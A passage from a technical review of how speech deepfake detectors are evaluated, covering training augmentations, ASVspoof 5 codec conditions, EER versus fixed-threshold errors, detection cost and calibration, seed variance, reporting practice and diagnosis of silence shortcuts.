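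Lopez and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on ASVspoof 5 data only. The table shows its test-set EER for each of four training recipes.

| Augmentation | EER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.68 |
| EnCodec | 7.58 |
| White noise, room reverberation and RawBoost | 3.57 |
| White noise, room reverberation, RawBoost and 8 kHz resampling | 4.98 |

EnCodec was the hardest codec in the test data, but training on it improved the result by only a tenth of a point. Three general distortions that did not imitate any codec halved the error. Because the three were always used together, the experiment can't show which one helped. Resampling made the result worse, and the researchers think it was redundant because their detector already ignores everything outside 300 to 3,400 Hz.

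They then compared many more recipes by their EERs on the test sets and presented the one with the lowest average. Its EER on the full ASVspoof 5 test set was 4.48%, against 5.56% for the best single system in the challenge. Some of that advantage may come from choosing the recipe on the test data.

*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports that applying a random codec to every training recording doubled the training data but did not improve the detector. RawBoost did not help substantially either. The XMUspeech team suspected that the training data had already been through codecs. This may be partly right because the real speech came from MP3 audiobooks, although the challenge organisers encoded only the evaluation recordings.

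Maciejko (2026), in *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet*, tried three recipes on four networks trained on ASVspoof 2019. Two were the existing detectors RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST, and the other two were versions of these whose input stage was replaced with LEAF, which uses adjustable filters. The codecs were A-law, mu-law, MP3, G.727 and Ogg. The second recipe added room reverberation or background sound to about five sixths of the recordings.

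| Network | No augmentation | Codecs | Reverberation or background sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.13 | 3.07 | 6.49 | 6.08 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.78 | 2.09 | 4.34 | 4.06 |
| LEAF-RawNet2 | 3.81 | 7.75 | 7.93 | 9.56 |
| LEAF-RawGAT-ST | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.48 | 3.10 |

Maciejko concludes that codec augmentation works best and that reverberation and noise are ineffective. But all these scores come from the standard 2019 test set, which is clean, so they measure how each recipe affects performance on clean speech, not on noisy or compressed recordings. Even on clean speech, codecs helped only one of the four networks.

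The results also differed between kinds of spoof, which the overall figures don't show. Reverberation and background sound lowered RawNet2's EER on nine of the 13 spoofing algorithms but raised it on the other four. The largest rise was from 9.2% to 22.9% on A18, a voice conversion system. Voice conversion starts from a real recording, so its traces may be fainter and easier for noise to hide during training.

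### Did only the real speech in ASVspoof 5 go through codecs?

Lopez and colleagues blamed their detector's errors on the authentic test audio of ASVspoof 5, which they call "the only subset that underwent codec compression". If this were literally true, the test would be badly unfair.

The organisers' papers rule this out. In their 2024 overview, Wang and colleagues write that bona fide and spoofed recordings each received one of the codec conditions, which include no codec. They also write in their database paper and their 2026 account of the challenge that they applied encoding to evaluation data of both classes. *Spooftral* (2026), by a separate group, describes the data in the same way. The results from ARCAS, the commercial detector, are consistent with this, since many of the spoofs it missed had gone through EnCodec.

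Lopez and colleagues probably meant something else. Elsewhere they use "subset" for the training, validation and test parts of a dataset, and only the test part has codecs. On that reading the sentence is correct but ambiguous.

Their training data may explain why real speech caused the errors. They made fakes by passing real speech through 28 vocoders, and adding these to training with RawBoost raised the EER on the ASVspoof 5 sample from 11.87% to 19.26%. Like the detectors trained on codec-rebuilt fakes, the resulting detector may have learned to treat rebuilt speech as fake because only the fakes in its training data had been rebuilt.

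If the test really had been one-sided, a program could have done well without examining the voice. Suppose the organisers had spread the real recordings evenly over the twelve conditions and left every spoof uncompressed. A program that simply accepted any recording with codec traces would accept eleven twelfths of the real speech and could not tell the rest from the spoofs. Its EER would be about 7.7%, far below the AASIST baseline's 29.12%. A detector that mistook codec traces for signs of synthesis would do much worse on this test than on a fair one.

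The misreading could also lead developers to compress only the real speech in their training data, to match the supposed test. A detector trained on that data could learn to treat compression as a sign that speech is real.

Whether the test treats real and fake recordings exactly alike also depends on how often each class received each codec, and at which bit rates. ASVspoof 5 users can check the first of these by counting the real and fake recordings in each codec condition.

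## Scoring the test

Computing the EER involves choosing a new threshold for each set of recordings, whereas a deployed detector keeps a threshold chosen beforehand. A perturbation can therefore make a detector useless in practice without changing its EER.

The ten invented scores from the first section illustrate this. Their EER on clean audio is 20%, at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank adopts that threshold and keeps it.

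| Effect of the perturbation on the scores | EER | Bona fide rejected at 0.5 | Spoofs accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All fall by 2 | 20% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| All rise by 1.5 | 20% | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Bona fide fall by 3.2, spoofs by 1.6 | 40% | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

When all the scores fall by 2, the bank rejects four out of five genuine callers. Moving the threshold to −1.5 would restore the original error rates, but the bank has no labelled recordings to work that out from. The detector in the last row rejects every caller at the bank's threshold, although it appears to be wrong 40% of the time.

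Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that any change to the scores that preserves their order, not only a constant shift, leaves the EER unchanged. With an adjusted threshold, the detector can still accept exactly the same sets of recordings as before, so the possible pairs of error rates are the same.

### What fixed thresholds reveal

Zhou and Wang set the threshold of the public detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 test data, where its EER was 0.21%. They kept that threshold when they ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from social media, and on part of the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data. Staněk and colleagues did something similar on ASVspoof 5 for their three WavLM detectors. They masked silence inside the detector by replacing most of its internal representation of each pause with the average for pauses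 in real speech. The table gives both sets of results in per cent.

| Detector | Test | EER | Bona fide rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R with AASIST | In-the-Wild | 11.18 | 78.7 | 0.3 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | ASVspoof 2021 (part) | 7.92 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| WavLM with AASIST | Silence masked | 5.08 | 0.01 | 99.99 |
| WavLM with SLS | Silence masked | 4.54 | 0.90 | 47.01 |
| WavLM with CA-MHFA | Silence masked | 5.32 | 5.19 | 5.50 |

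Masking silence raised the EER of the WavLM detector with AASIST by only one percentage point, from 4.06%, but the share of spoofs the detector accepted rose from 4% to nearly all. Judged by EER alone, masking silence would look like a very mild alteration. The compressor experiment in the loudness section is a less extreme case of the same mismatch between EER and accepted spoofs.

Zhou and Wang tested only one detector, and they changed the whole dataset at once, so their figures don't show the effect of any single perturbation. The exact threshold mattered little. The 2019 error rates move in small steps, so any threshold between 4.97 and 5.44 would have balanced them, and using 5.44 raised the rejections on In-the-Wild only from 78.7% to 80.2%.

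Setting the threshold on the clean copies of the test recordings, as Staněk and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the perturbation. Setting it on separate development data is closer to real use, but the errors then also reflect any ordinary difference between the two datasets. Reporting the errors on the clean test recordings at the development threshold separates that difference from the effect of the perturbation.

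*AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit that runs detectors on many datasets, reports accuracy at one threshold for all of them, on the grounds that EERs show only the best a detector could do on each dataset. Accuracy can mislead when the classes are unequal. The ASVspoof 2019 test set has about 63,000 fake recordings and 7,000 real ones, according to *Towards generalisable and calibrated synthetic speech detection with self-supervised representations* (2023), so a program that called everything fake would be 90% accurate. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this. Zhou and Wang also average them into a half total error rate, which is 39.5% for In-the-Wild.

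### Detection cost and calibration

ASVspoof 5 calculated the detection cost (DCF) with this formula, using parameters that *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) lists:

DCF = w × (share of bona fide rejected) + (share of spoofs accepted)

w = (cost of a rejection / cost of an accepted spoof) × (1 − π) / π

Here π is the expected share of spoofs. The organisers set the penalty for accepting a spoof at ten times the penalty for rejecting an honest caller, and set π at 5%, so w = 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Rejections still get more weight because 19 honest callers are expected for every spoof. A detector that accepts everyone scores 1, so 1 is a useful baseline to beat.

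Wang and colleagues distinguish two versions of the DCF. The minimum DCF uses the best threshold for the test data, so, like the EER, it doesn't measure how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. The actual DCF uses a threshold fixed in advance at −ln(w), or −0.64, which is optimal if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. On that scale, a score of 2 means the recording is about seven times as probable if the speech is real as if it is fake.

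If we read the ten invented scores that way, with a threshold of −0.64, the detector rejects no real speech on clean audio and accepts two of the five spoofs. Its actual and minimum DCF are both 0.4. When all the scores fall by 2, it rejects two of the five real recordings and accepts no spoofs. The actual DCF rises to 0.76, while the minimum stays at 0.4 and the EER at 20%. The gap between the actual and minimum DCF measures the loss from a badly placed threshold.

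Scores that can be read as log-likelihood ratios are calibrated. The usual measure of this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which needs no threshold:

Cllr = ½ × [mean over bona fide of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) + mean over spoofs of log₂(1 + e^s)]

where s is the score. A detector that always answers 0, meaning "no idea", has a Cllr of 1. Anything above 1 is worse than no information, because the scores are confidently wrong.

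In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for two detectors on ASVspoof 5. One, ResNet18, is a convolutional network trained from scratch, and the other builds on a large pre-trained speech model. To calibrate each detector, they used logistic regression on the development data to learn one multiplier and one constant.

| Detector | Data | Cllr before | Cllr after | Actual DCF before | Actual DCF after |
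|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Development | 4.143 | 0.538 | 0.741 | 0.283 |
| ResNet18 | Evaluation | 5.919 | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.723 |
| Pre-trained model | Development | 0.403 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| Pre-trained model | Evaluation | 1.279 | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

Calibration nearly halved the better detector's cost on the evaluation data without any retraining. It could not have changed the EER, because it preserves the order of the scores. In principle, the raw scores should already have been calibrated, because the team had converted the networks' output probabilities into log-likelihood ratios. The team attributes the miscalibration to overfitting and differences between training and test data. Even after calibration, the better detector's cost was almost five times as high on the evaluation data as on the development data. Part of this increase arose because the evaluation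 data were harder to classify, as the detector's EER also rose from 1.2% to 8.1%.

Recalibrating on the altered recordings would require labels. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that don't need labels, and none helped on both of their datasets. The most successful one treats the top quarter of scores as real speech and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a new threshold to those guesses. On In-the-Wild, it cut rejections of real speech from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the 2021 data, where 96% of the recordings are spoofs, the top quarter was mostly fake too, and the detector accepted everything. Another correction, borrowed from speaker verification, rescales each score using the scores of the most similar recordings. It raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 11.2% to 60.2%.

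*What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) tests whether adjusting thresholds can fix a detector that works better for one gender than the other. Six ways of setting the thresholds, including one that used the test labels, left the EER gap at 1.317 percentage points. The false positive rate passed 70% when the spoofing method at test time differed from the one used for calibration. A calibrated detector therefore still has to be tested on each perturbation at its calibrated threshold. The tester should calibrate on clean development data and keep the threshold fixed, because otherwise the test will measure how well they can recalibrate.

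### Pooled and separate results

Pooling means calculating one EER over recordings from several conditions. This can be misleading, as the deepfake task of ASVspoof 2021 shows. Its test recordings came from ASVspoof 2019 and the voice conversion challenges of 2018 and 2020, but entrants had trained only on speech from ASVspoof 2019. Liu and colleagues recalculated the EERs, in per cent, for different combinations of sources.

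| Bona fide from | Spoofs from | Best entry | RawNet2 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.63 | 22.38 |
| 2018 challenge | All | 23.39 | 34.44 |
| 2020 challenge | All | 16.98 | 31.48 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33 | 6.21 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2018 and 2020 challenges | 0.60 | 3.09 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All | 0.55 | 3.56 |

The errors came with unfamiliar real speech. Every row covers all nine compression conditions, including lower-rate MP3, and the best entry still reached 0.33% on 2019 speech, so compression was not the main difficulty. The fifth row shows that unfamiliar spoofs were not the main difficulty either. Liu and colleagues plotted the scores and found that spoofs from all three sources scored much alike, while real speech from the two voice conversion challenges scored consistently lower than real speech from 2019.

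Pauses may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues scored each recording only by its share of non-speech, and this score separated the 2019 real speech from the 2018 real speech with an EER of 11.90%. Since both sets are genuine, the score was separating two collections, not real speech from fake. It could hardly distinguish the 2018 and 2020 collections (43.14%).

A pooled EER also depends on how many recordings each source contributes. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the EER threshold was −3.78 with one set of recordings and 1.95 when a smaller set replaced it. With both sets together, the threshold was −3.67, close to that of the larger set alone. Cutting the larger set to 1% of its size moved the threshold back towards 1.95. A tester who pools 10,000 clean recordings with 500 noisy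 ones will therefore learn very little about how noise affects the detector.

Kwok and colleagues propose calculating a separate EER for each combination of real speech type and synthesiser. They did this for nine types of real speech and 164 synthesisers, then reported the average and worst EER for each type of speech. These are some of the results, in per cent, for the best of their three detectors.

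| Real speech | Average EER | Worst EER |
|---|---|---|
| Read news sentences | 1 | 31 |
| Clean audiobooks | 3 | 43 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 7 | 73 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14 | 90 |

The average error was twice as high for the same speakers and meetings when the microphone was across the room. The worst figure needs care because it comes from one synthesiser out of 164, and the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) takes a middle course with the same kind of data and averages the EERs by type of real speech and by the synthesiser's release year.

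Separate EERs are comparable across perturbations only if every condition has the same mix of speakers, sources and spoofs.

### A model of the scores

To find out which class a perturbation moves, Shim and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores themselves, and Sahidullah and colleagues developed it further. For one test recording, the model is

s = μ + d·y + β_bon·Δ_bon + β_spf·Δ_spf + ε

| Term | Meaning |
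|---|---|
| s | The recording's score |
| μ | The average spoof score when nobody has planted a cue |
| d | The gap between the average bona fide and spoof scores, also without a cue |
| y | 1 for bona fide, 0 for a spoof |
| Δ_bon | 1 if the recording's treatment differs from that of the bona fide training speech, otherwise 0 |
| Δ_spf | The same, compared with the training spoofs |
| β_bon, β_spf | How far each kind of difference moves the score |
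| ε | Everything else, assumed to follow a bell curve of the same width for both classes |

The two β values were equal and opposite, so the papers report a single number, β, with β_spf = β and β_bon = −β. A recording gains β if its treatment doesn't match that of the training spoofs, and loses β if its treatment doesn't match that of the bona fide training speech.

This is a linear mixed-effects model, which combines fixed effects like these with random variation between groups, such as speakers. The version for planted cues includes all the random variation in ε, so it amounts to an ordinary regression.

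Take the GMM with added noise, where d = 0.120 and β = 0.533. Suppose the tester adds noise to the bona fide speech in both training and test. A noisy bona fide test recording matches the bona fide training speech but not the spoofs, so its average score is μ + d + β. A clean spoof matches the training spoofs but not the bona fide speech, so its average is μ − β. The gap between them is

d + 2β = 0.120 + 1.066 = 1.186

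Now suppose the noise is on the bona fide speech in training but on the spoofs in the test. The clean bona fide recordings now resemble the training spoofs and average μ + d − β, while the noisy spoofs average μ + β. The gap becomes

d − 2β = 0.120 − 1.066 = −0.946

A negative gap means that the average spoof scores higher than the average bona fide recording, which is why the EER passes 50%.

### Checking the model against the EERs

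The model can be tested, because it implies an EER. With two bell curves of equal width, the errors balance at a threshold halfway between the two averages. If σ is the standard deviation of each curve, then

EER = Φ(−gap / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For noise, the published variance of ε is 0.771, so σ = 0.878. The gap of 1.186 gives Φ(−0.675), or 25%, and the gap of −0.946 gives Φ(0.539), or 70%. The next table repeats the calculation for all five perturbations of the GMM and compares the results with the measured EERs, in per cent.

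| Perturbation | d | β | Same class, implied | Same class, measured | Opposite classes, implied | Opposite classes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.287 | 0.513 | 23 | 0.00 | 66 | 97.85–99.99 |
| Noise | 0.120 | 0.533 | 25 | 0.00–0.01 | 70 | 99.98–99.99 |
| Loudness | 0.806 | 0.002 | 34 | 7.61–7.83 | 34 | 8.44–9.00 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 0.243 | 0.341 | 31 | 0.57–2.40 | 59 | 81.67–90.53 |
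| Mu-law | 0.549 | 0.173 | 32 | 0.38–0.41 | 46 | 78.79–82.02 |

The model predicts the right direction for MP3, noise and non-speech zeroing, but the size is badly wrong. For mu-law, the direction is wrong too, since the model implies an EER just under 50% and the measured EER is about 80%.

Much of the error comes from how the researchers prepared the scores. They standardised them separately for each configuration, so that every set had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About nine in ten test recordings are spoofs. Suppose a cue separates the classes almost perfectly, with a gap of 3. For the overall average to be 0, the spoofs must average −0.3 and the bona fide recordings 2.7. When the cue switches sides, the averages become 0.3 and −2.7. The cue thus moves the bona fide scores nine times as far as the spoof scores, but the model has only one β for both. The regression settles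 on an average weighted by the number of recordings:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.54

The published coefficient for noise is 0.533, as one would expect from an almost perfect shortcut. But adding 2β to d gives a gap of about 1 instead of 3. A gap of 3 would imply an EER of about 0.03%, close to the measured one.

The loudness result needs another explanation, because β is almost zero there and the model still implies an EER of 34% instead of about 8%. The error probably comes from assuming that scores follow bell curves. In a separate analysis of clean data, Sahidullah and colleagues let the average score vary by speaker and by spoofing algorithm. For the GMM, the variance between algorithms was 8.57, against 2.69 for the residual and 0.10 between speakers. Spoof scores that vary this much between algorithms don't form a single bell curve, and a few very low-scoring algorithms can stretch the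 scale without affecting the EER.

Standardising also removes any shift common to all the scores, because it subtracts each configuration's own average, and this is the kind of shift that makes a fixed threshold fail. The coefficients are still useful for ranking how strongly a detector picks up different cues, and they correctly single out loudness as harmless to the GMM. Reporting the average and standard deviation of each class's raw scores in each condition, or scaling all the scores by the clean ones, is a simpler way to show which class's scores moved and how far.

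### How much of a difference is luck

Changing a network's random starting point, or seed, shifts its EER and can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained AASIST3, a successor of AASIST, with eight recipes and three seeds each, and tested the results on five datasets. One recipe added a term so weak that it was practically the same as the standard recipe. With the first seed, its average EER was 30.7%, against 34.9% for the standard recipe, an improvement large enough to publish. With the second seed, its average EER was 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. On each dataset, the typical spread between seeds (a standard deviation of 6 to 12 percentage points) was larger than the spread between the recipes' averages (1 to 6 points).

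These detectors were trained for at most four passes through the data and performed poorly, so a well-trained one should vary less between seeds. But three seeds can also agree by chance. The standard recipe's three average EERs differed by less than a point, although its EERs on the ASVspoof 5 test set alone had a standard deviation of 9 points.

Four of the 24 runs had "collapsed", with the network giving nearly the same internal representation to every recording. Their average EERs of 48% to 53% looked like ordinary bad results. A histogram of the scores is a quick check for collapse, and a detector that gives every recording the same score should count as performing at chance.

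A second source of uncertainty is the choice of test recordings. For an error rate p measured on n independent recordings, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 7,000 bona fide recordings and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Recordings by the same speaker are not independent, so the real interval is wider.

*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) handles this by resampling. It estimates the difference between two detectors' EERs on many random draws from the test data, with separate analyses that draw matched examples, whole groups of held-out data or whole speakers (705 of them). A tester can do the same with clean and altered copies, keeping each pair together so that the interval describes the change in EER. If the conclusion is meant to cover new synthesisers, the tester should also resample whole spoofing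 algorithms. The variances above suggest that algorithms matter far more than speakers, and ASVspoof 2019 has only 13 algorithms in its test set.

A comparison of trained detectors needs both retraining and resampling, because they measure different sources of variation. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) applies its significance tests to EERs averaged over several training runs, which is a reasonable compromise when there are many systems to compare.

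### What to report

After the 2019 challenge, Nautsch and colleagues noted that some results seemed impossible to reproduce, and suggested a common format for describing systems. A report on a perturbation test should contain at least the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset and version, number of real and fake recordings per condition, their sources, and which groups the tester altered |
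| Perturbations | Type, order, range and distribution of settings, probability for each class, and the actual settings of each file |
| Software | Name and version of every encoder, decoder, resampler and loudness meter, and the final file format |
| Scores | Whether a high score means real or fake, and which class counts as "positive" |
| EER | Clean and altered, for each condition and, where numbers allow, each spoofing algorithm and source of real speech |
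| Fixed-threshold errors | False rejections and false acceptances separately, with the threshold and the data used to set it |
| Cost and calibration | Weights, minimum and actual DCF, Cllr, and the data used for calibration |
| Training runs | Number of seeds, the average and the spread, including runs that failed |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the change from clean to altered, and what was resampled |

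Shim and colleagues give a good model for the perturbation entry. They name their MP3 encoder (lameenc), the edition of the loudness standard (BS.1770-4), the range of every setting and the output format. They omit the software version numbers, which would make the entry complete.

The table includes "positive" because papers disagree on which class it refers to, so the same term can describe opposite errors. Kwok and colleagues count spoofs as the positive class, so their false positive is a rejected real recording, whereas the ASVspoof organisers' false alarm is an accepted spoof.

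The most useful thing to publish is a file listing every recording's score, label, condition and settings. With that file, anyone can recalculate the EER, try another threshold or error weighting, or split the results by source, as Liu and colleagues did when they traced the 2021 errors to the real speech.

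## Finding out why performance fell

Scores show which recordings a detector gets wrong after a perturbation, but not why. There are three usual explanations, and each needs a different response.

- The detector lost a shortcut. It had relied on a cue such as a long opening silence, and the perturbation removed the cue or gave it to the other class. The developer should take the cue out of the training data.
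- The perturbation hid genuine traces of synthesis. Better training can recover only what the altered recording still contains.
- The conditions changed. The traces are still there, but the recordings sound unlike those in the training data. Training on similar recordings should help.

These explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one can be true of the same detector.

| Question | Lost shortcut | Hidden traces | Changed conditions |
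|---|---|---|---|
| Do real and fake speech differ in this property in the training data? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Which detectors get worse? | Those trained on data with the cue | All | Those that never trained on such recordings |
| Does training on altered recordings bring the error back down? | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Does removing the property from the training data help on datasets without the cue? | Yes | No | Not by itself |

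### Looking for class differences in the data

A detector can only learn a shortcut that exists in its training data, so it makes sense to examine the data first. Sahidullah and colleagues measure one property that a detector should ignore, such as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) or the share of non-speech, and train a "nuisance classifier" to predict the label from that number alone. The classifier works like the LFCC-based GMM, and its score ℓ is also a log-likelihood ratio.

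Here, however, a good result is an EER of 50%, which means that the property does not help predict the label. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the EER was 34.14% with SNR and 20.45% with the share of non-speech. Sahidullah and colleagues describe the class difference as larger for SNR, because the average ℓ of the two classes differs by 1.43 for SNR and by 0.26 for the share of non-speech. But ℓ also varies much more between recordings for SNR, and the lower EER shows that the share of non-speech separates the classes better.

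Other researchers have found much the same using only silence on speech from the 2019 data.

| Source | What the classifier used | EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* | Length of the opening silence | 15.1 |
| *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* | Silence at both ends, 30 dB below the loudest frame | 18.82 |
| *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* | Silence at both ends, 40 dB below the loudest frame | 23.40 |
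| Liu and colleagues | Share of non-speech frames | 24.98 |

The difference is easy to see without a classifier. At the 40 dB setting, the median opening silence in the test set is 0.77 seconds for bona fide speech and 0.05 seconds for spoofs.

A detector does not necessarily use every available cue. To check this, Sahidullah and colleagues added ℓ to their regression model of the detector's scores, with a separate slope for each class. For bona fide speech, a rise of 1 in the silence ℓ went with a rise of 3.78 in the GMM's score and 3.89 in the score of AASIST with RawBoost. The slopes for SNR were only −0.38 and −0.18. This difference is partly due to the different spreads of ℓ, but after adjusting for them, bona fide scores still changed about three times as much with silence as with SNR for the GMM, and more than six times as much for AASIST.

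The slopes for spoofs are harder to explain. They are negative (−2.67 for the GMM and −1.49 for AASIST), so spoofs with more human-like amounts of silence scored lower. A detector that simply took silence as a sign of real speech would score them higher. Longer pauses may give the detector more evidence that the speech is fake. Zhang and colleagues found that the pauses in spoofs depend on how the system produces its waveform. Some voice conversion systems reproduce breathing but not the small sounds of lips touching, and systems that join pieces of recorded speech leave bursts across all frequencies at the joins.

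Rubio and colleagues compare the classes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and highest for distributions that don't overlap. They calculated it for each of their 11 acoustic measurements, once on the training data and once on the test data. A measurement with a high divergence in the training data and a low one in the test data is a fragile shortcut, because a detector can learn to use it but it helps little on the test data.

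Measurements of non-speech had high divergence between the classes in both parts of ASVspoof 2019, so the standard test doesn't show whether a detector relies on them. The divergence was lower on the 2021 test data and almost vanished on the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the organisers had trimmed the silence. Signal quality hardly separated the classes in any dataset. The results also varied by algorithm, and some spoofs could be recognised from the opening non-speech alone. As with energy, adding the ASVspoof 5 training data made the classes differ more in non-speech.

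The divergence doesn't depend on which class has the higher values, so it would detect the spike of identical peak levels that a single threshold misses. But unlike an EER, it can't be compared directly with a detector's performance. Both methods cover only the properties somebody thought to measure.

### A causal diagram and five detectors

After finding a class difference, the tester has to find out whether the detector depends on it. Rubio and colleagues start from a causal diagram. A recording comes from a human vocal tract or a synthesiser, and its origin leaves two kinds of mark on the waveform. The first is traces of synthesis itself, such as phase errors from a vocoder. The second is habits of a particular production process, such as leaving no pause at the start or scaling every file to the same peak. Codecs and telephone lines also change the waveform, but are unrelated to its origin.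 The detector turns the waveform into an internal representation and then into a decision.

An ideal detector's representation would depend only on the traces of synthesis. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector depends on a shortcut if a production habit is associated with the label in the training data and the representation contains information about that habit beyond what the traces of synthesis explain. The divergence analysis tests the first condition, and perturbations are meant to test the second.

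The test used the five XLS-R detectors from the 8 kHz results in the mu-law section, all of which feed XLS-R's output into RawGAT-ST. The wide mix of augmentations randomly trims non-speech, adds room reverberation, background noise and RawBoost distortions, simulates telephone codecs and blanks out short stretches. It leaves 20% of recordings unchanged.

They then altered the 2019 and 2021 test sets, first only the spoofs and then both classes. Besides the white noise, peak-level changes and 8 kHz resampling described in earlier sections, they added four seconds of zeros or white noise at the start or end, or removed one of three frequency bands (0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz). They kept the threshold that worked best on the clean recordings.

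### Relative degradation and its trap

Rubio and colleagues report each result as relative degradation:

δ = (cost on altered recordings − cost on clean recordings) / cost on clean recordings

A δ of 0 means no change and a δ of 1 means the cost doubled. The table gives δ for three alterations applied to both classes in the 2019 test set, with the resulting cost, calculated from δ and the clean cost, in brackets.

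| Training data and augmentation | Clean cost | Four seconds of zeros at the start | White noise at 5 dB | 0–2 kHz removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, XLS-R kept fixed | 0.109 | +0.82 (0.20) | +4.02 (0.55) | +15.96 (1.85) |
| 2019, RawBoost | 0.004 | +63.07 (0.26) | +5.07 (0.02) | +32.99 (0.14) |
| 2019, wide mix | 0.203 | −0.11 (0.18) | +1.13 (0.43) | +8.03 (1.83) |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | +14.94 (0.10) | +49.66 (0.30) | +71.43 (0.43) |
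| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, wide mix | 0.261 | +0.98 (0.52) | +5.33 (1.65) | +3.78 (1.25) |

Adding opening silence raised the second detector's detection cost more than sixtyfold but slightly lowered that of the third, which had been trained on recordings with the silence trimmed. Replacing the added silence with white noise gave almost the same results (+65.29 and −0.10). Judged by δ, either change seems to severely harm the second detector but not the third.

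δ can mislead because it divides by the clean cost. The second detector has a large δ on recordings with added silence, but its final cost there, 0.26, is almost exactly the most broadly trained detector's cost on clean recordings (0.261). Similarly, the fourth detector has by far the largest δ in the noise column, but its cost in strong noise is less than 20% of the fifth detector's.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between datasets. When Rubio and colleagues put white noise at the start of spoofs only, the second detector's δ was +65.95 on the 2019 data and +0.67 on the 2021 data. They take this as evidence that the shortcut had largely stopped mattering in 2021. But the clean cost on the 2021 data was already 0.302, so the absolute increase in cost was about 0.20, compared with 0.26 on the 2019 data. If they normalised the cost in the usual way, the detector accepted about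 an extra 26% of the spoofs in 2019 and 20% in 2021.

Rubio and colleagues are aware that a tiny clean cost can inflate δ, and they print the clean costs for that reason.

### What the silence tests establish

Relative degradation exaggerates the damage, but there is still strong evidence that the second detector uses a silence shortcut. Almost all the increase in detection cost came from accepted spoofs, as one would expect from a detector trained on data in which real speech starts with a long silence. The same architecture hardly degraded when it was trained on the same dataset with silence trimmed. The fourth detector, trained on more data but without trimming, still went from 0.006 to about 0.10, so more data did not remove the shortcut.

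Rubio and colleagues go further and describe both detectors with wide-mix training as fully free of the shortcut. Their figures support this only for the 2019 version. For the version that also trained on ASVspoof 5, adding white noise at the start of recordings in both classes raised the cost from 0.26 to 0.91, while adding it to the spoofs alone lowered the cost to 0.19. Under the usual normalisation, this means the detector rejected a further 38% or so of the real recordings. It does not treat added noise as a sign of real speech, so this is not the same shortcut, but the detector is still sensitive to what comes before the voice.

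Rubio and colleagues don't state whether they altered the audio before or after preparing it for the detector. Altering it afterwards would explain two puzzling results. The detectors take about 4.04 seconds of audio, so if the program kept the first 4.04 seconds of each padded file, they would have received four seconds of padding and less than 40 milliseconds of the original. The costs were too low for that, since a detector with no information has a cost of at least 1. Rubio and colleagues also scale every input to the same peak, which should cancel any change of peak level, yet those changes moved the cost by up to 0.07.

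Adding silence may also affect how a network processes the speech itself. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* compares WavLM Base's features with and without zero padding. On 500 random recordings, padding changed the fourth-layer features of the original audio by about 31% of their size. This happens because the network's first layer normalises each channel over the whole input, including the zeros. XLS-R may not have this problem, since other models normalise differently.

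Rubio and colleagues also examined the detectors' internal representations of 2,000 recordings. In the RawBoost detectors, added silence scattered recordings of the same class and moved the two classes closer together. They call this definitive proof of a shortcut, but any unfamiliar audio could have the same effect, so the comparison between detectors with and without silence trimming is better evidence.

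They use telephone codecs as a contrast, treating similar losses across detectors as the mark of domain shift. On ASVspoof 2021, codecs degraded the second and third detectors by similar amounts (at most +0.81 and +0.68). The rule of thumb is useful, although one would expect the wide mix to reduce the loss, since it included simulated versions of those codecs.

### Can processing only hide the traces of synthesis?

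Rubio and colleagues base their diagnosis on the claim that processing a recording can hide the traces of synthesis but cannot change them. If the traces are still visible after processing and performance falls anyway, the detector must have relied on something else.

Processing a recording doesn't change how it was made, but it can change the traces of synthesis that a detector relies on. Added silence leaves every speech sample in place, so any traces in the speech remain. We can't assume the same for processing that rewrites the waveform. MP3 rounding, for example, can set a faint trace to zero, and if no detector can recover the trace, it makes no difference whether we call it hidden or removed. Neural codecs more clearly change the evidence, because they can add such traces to real speech.

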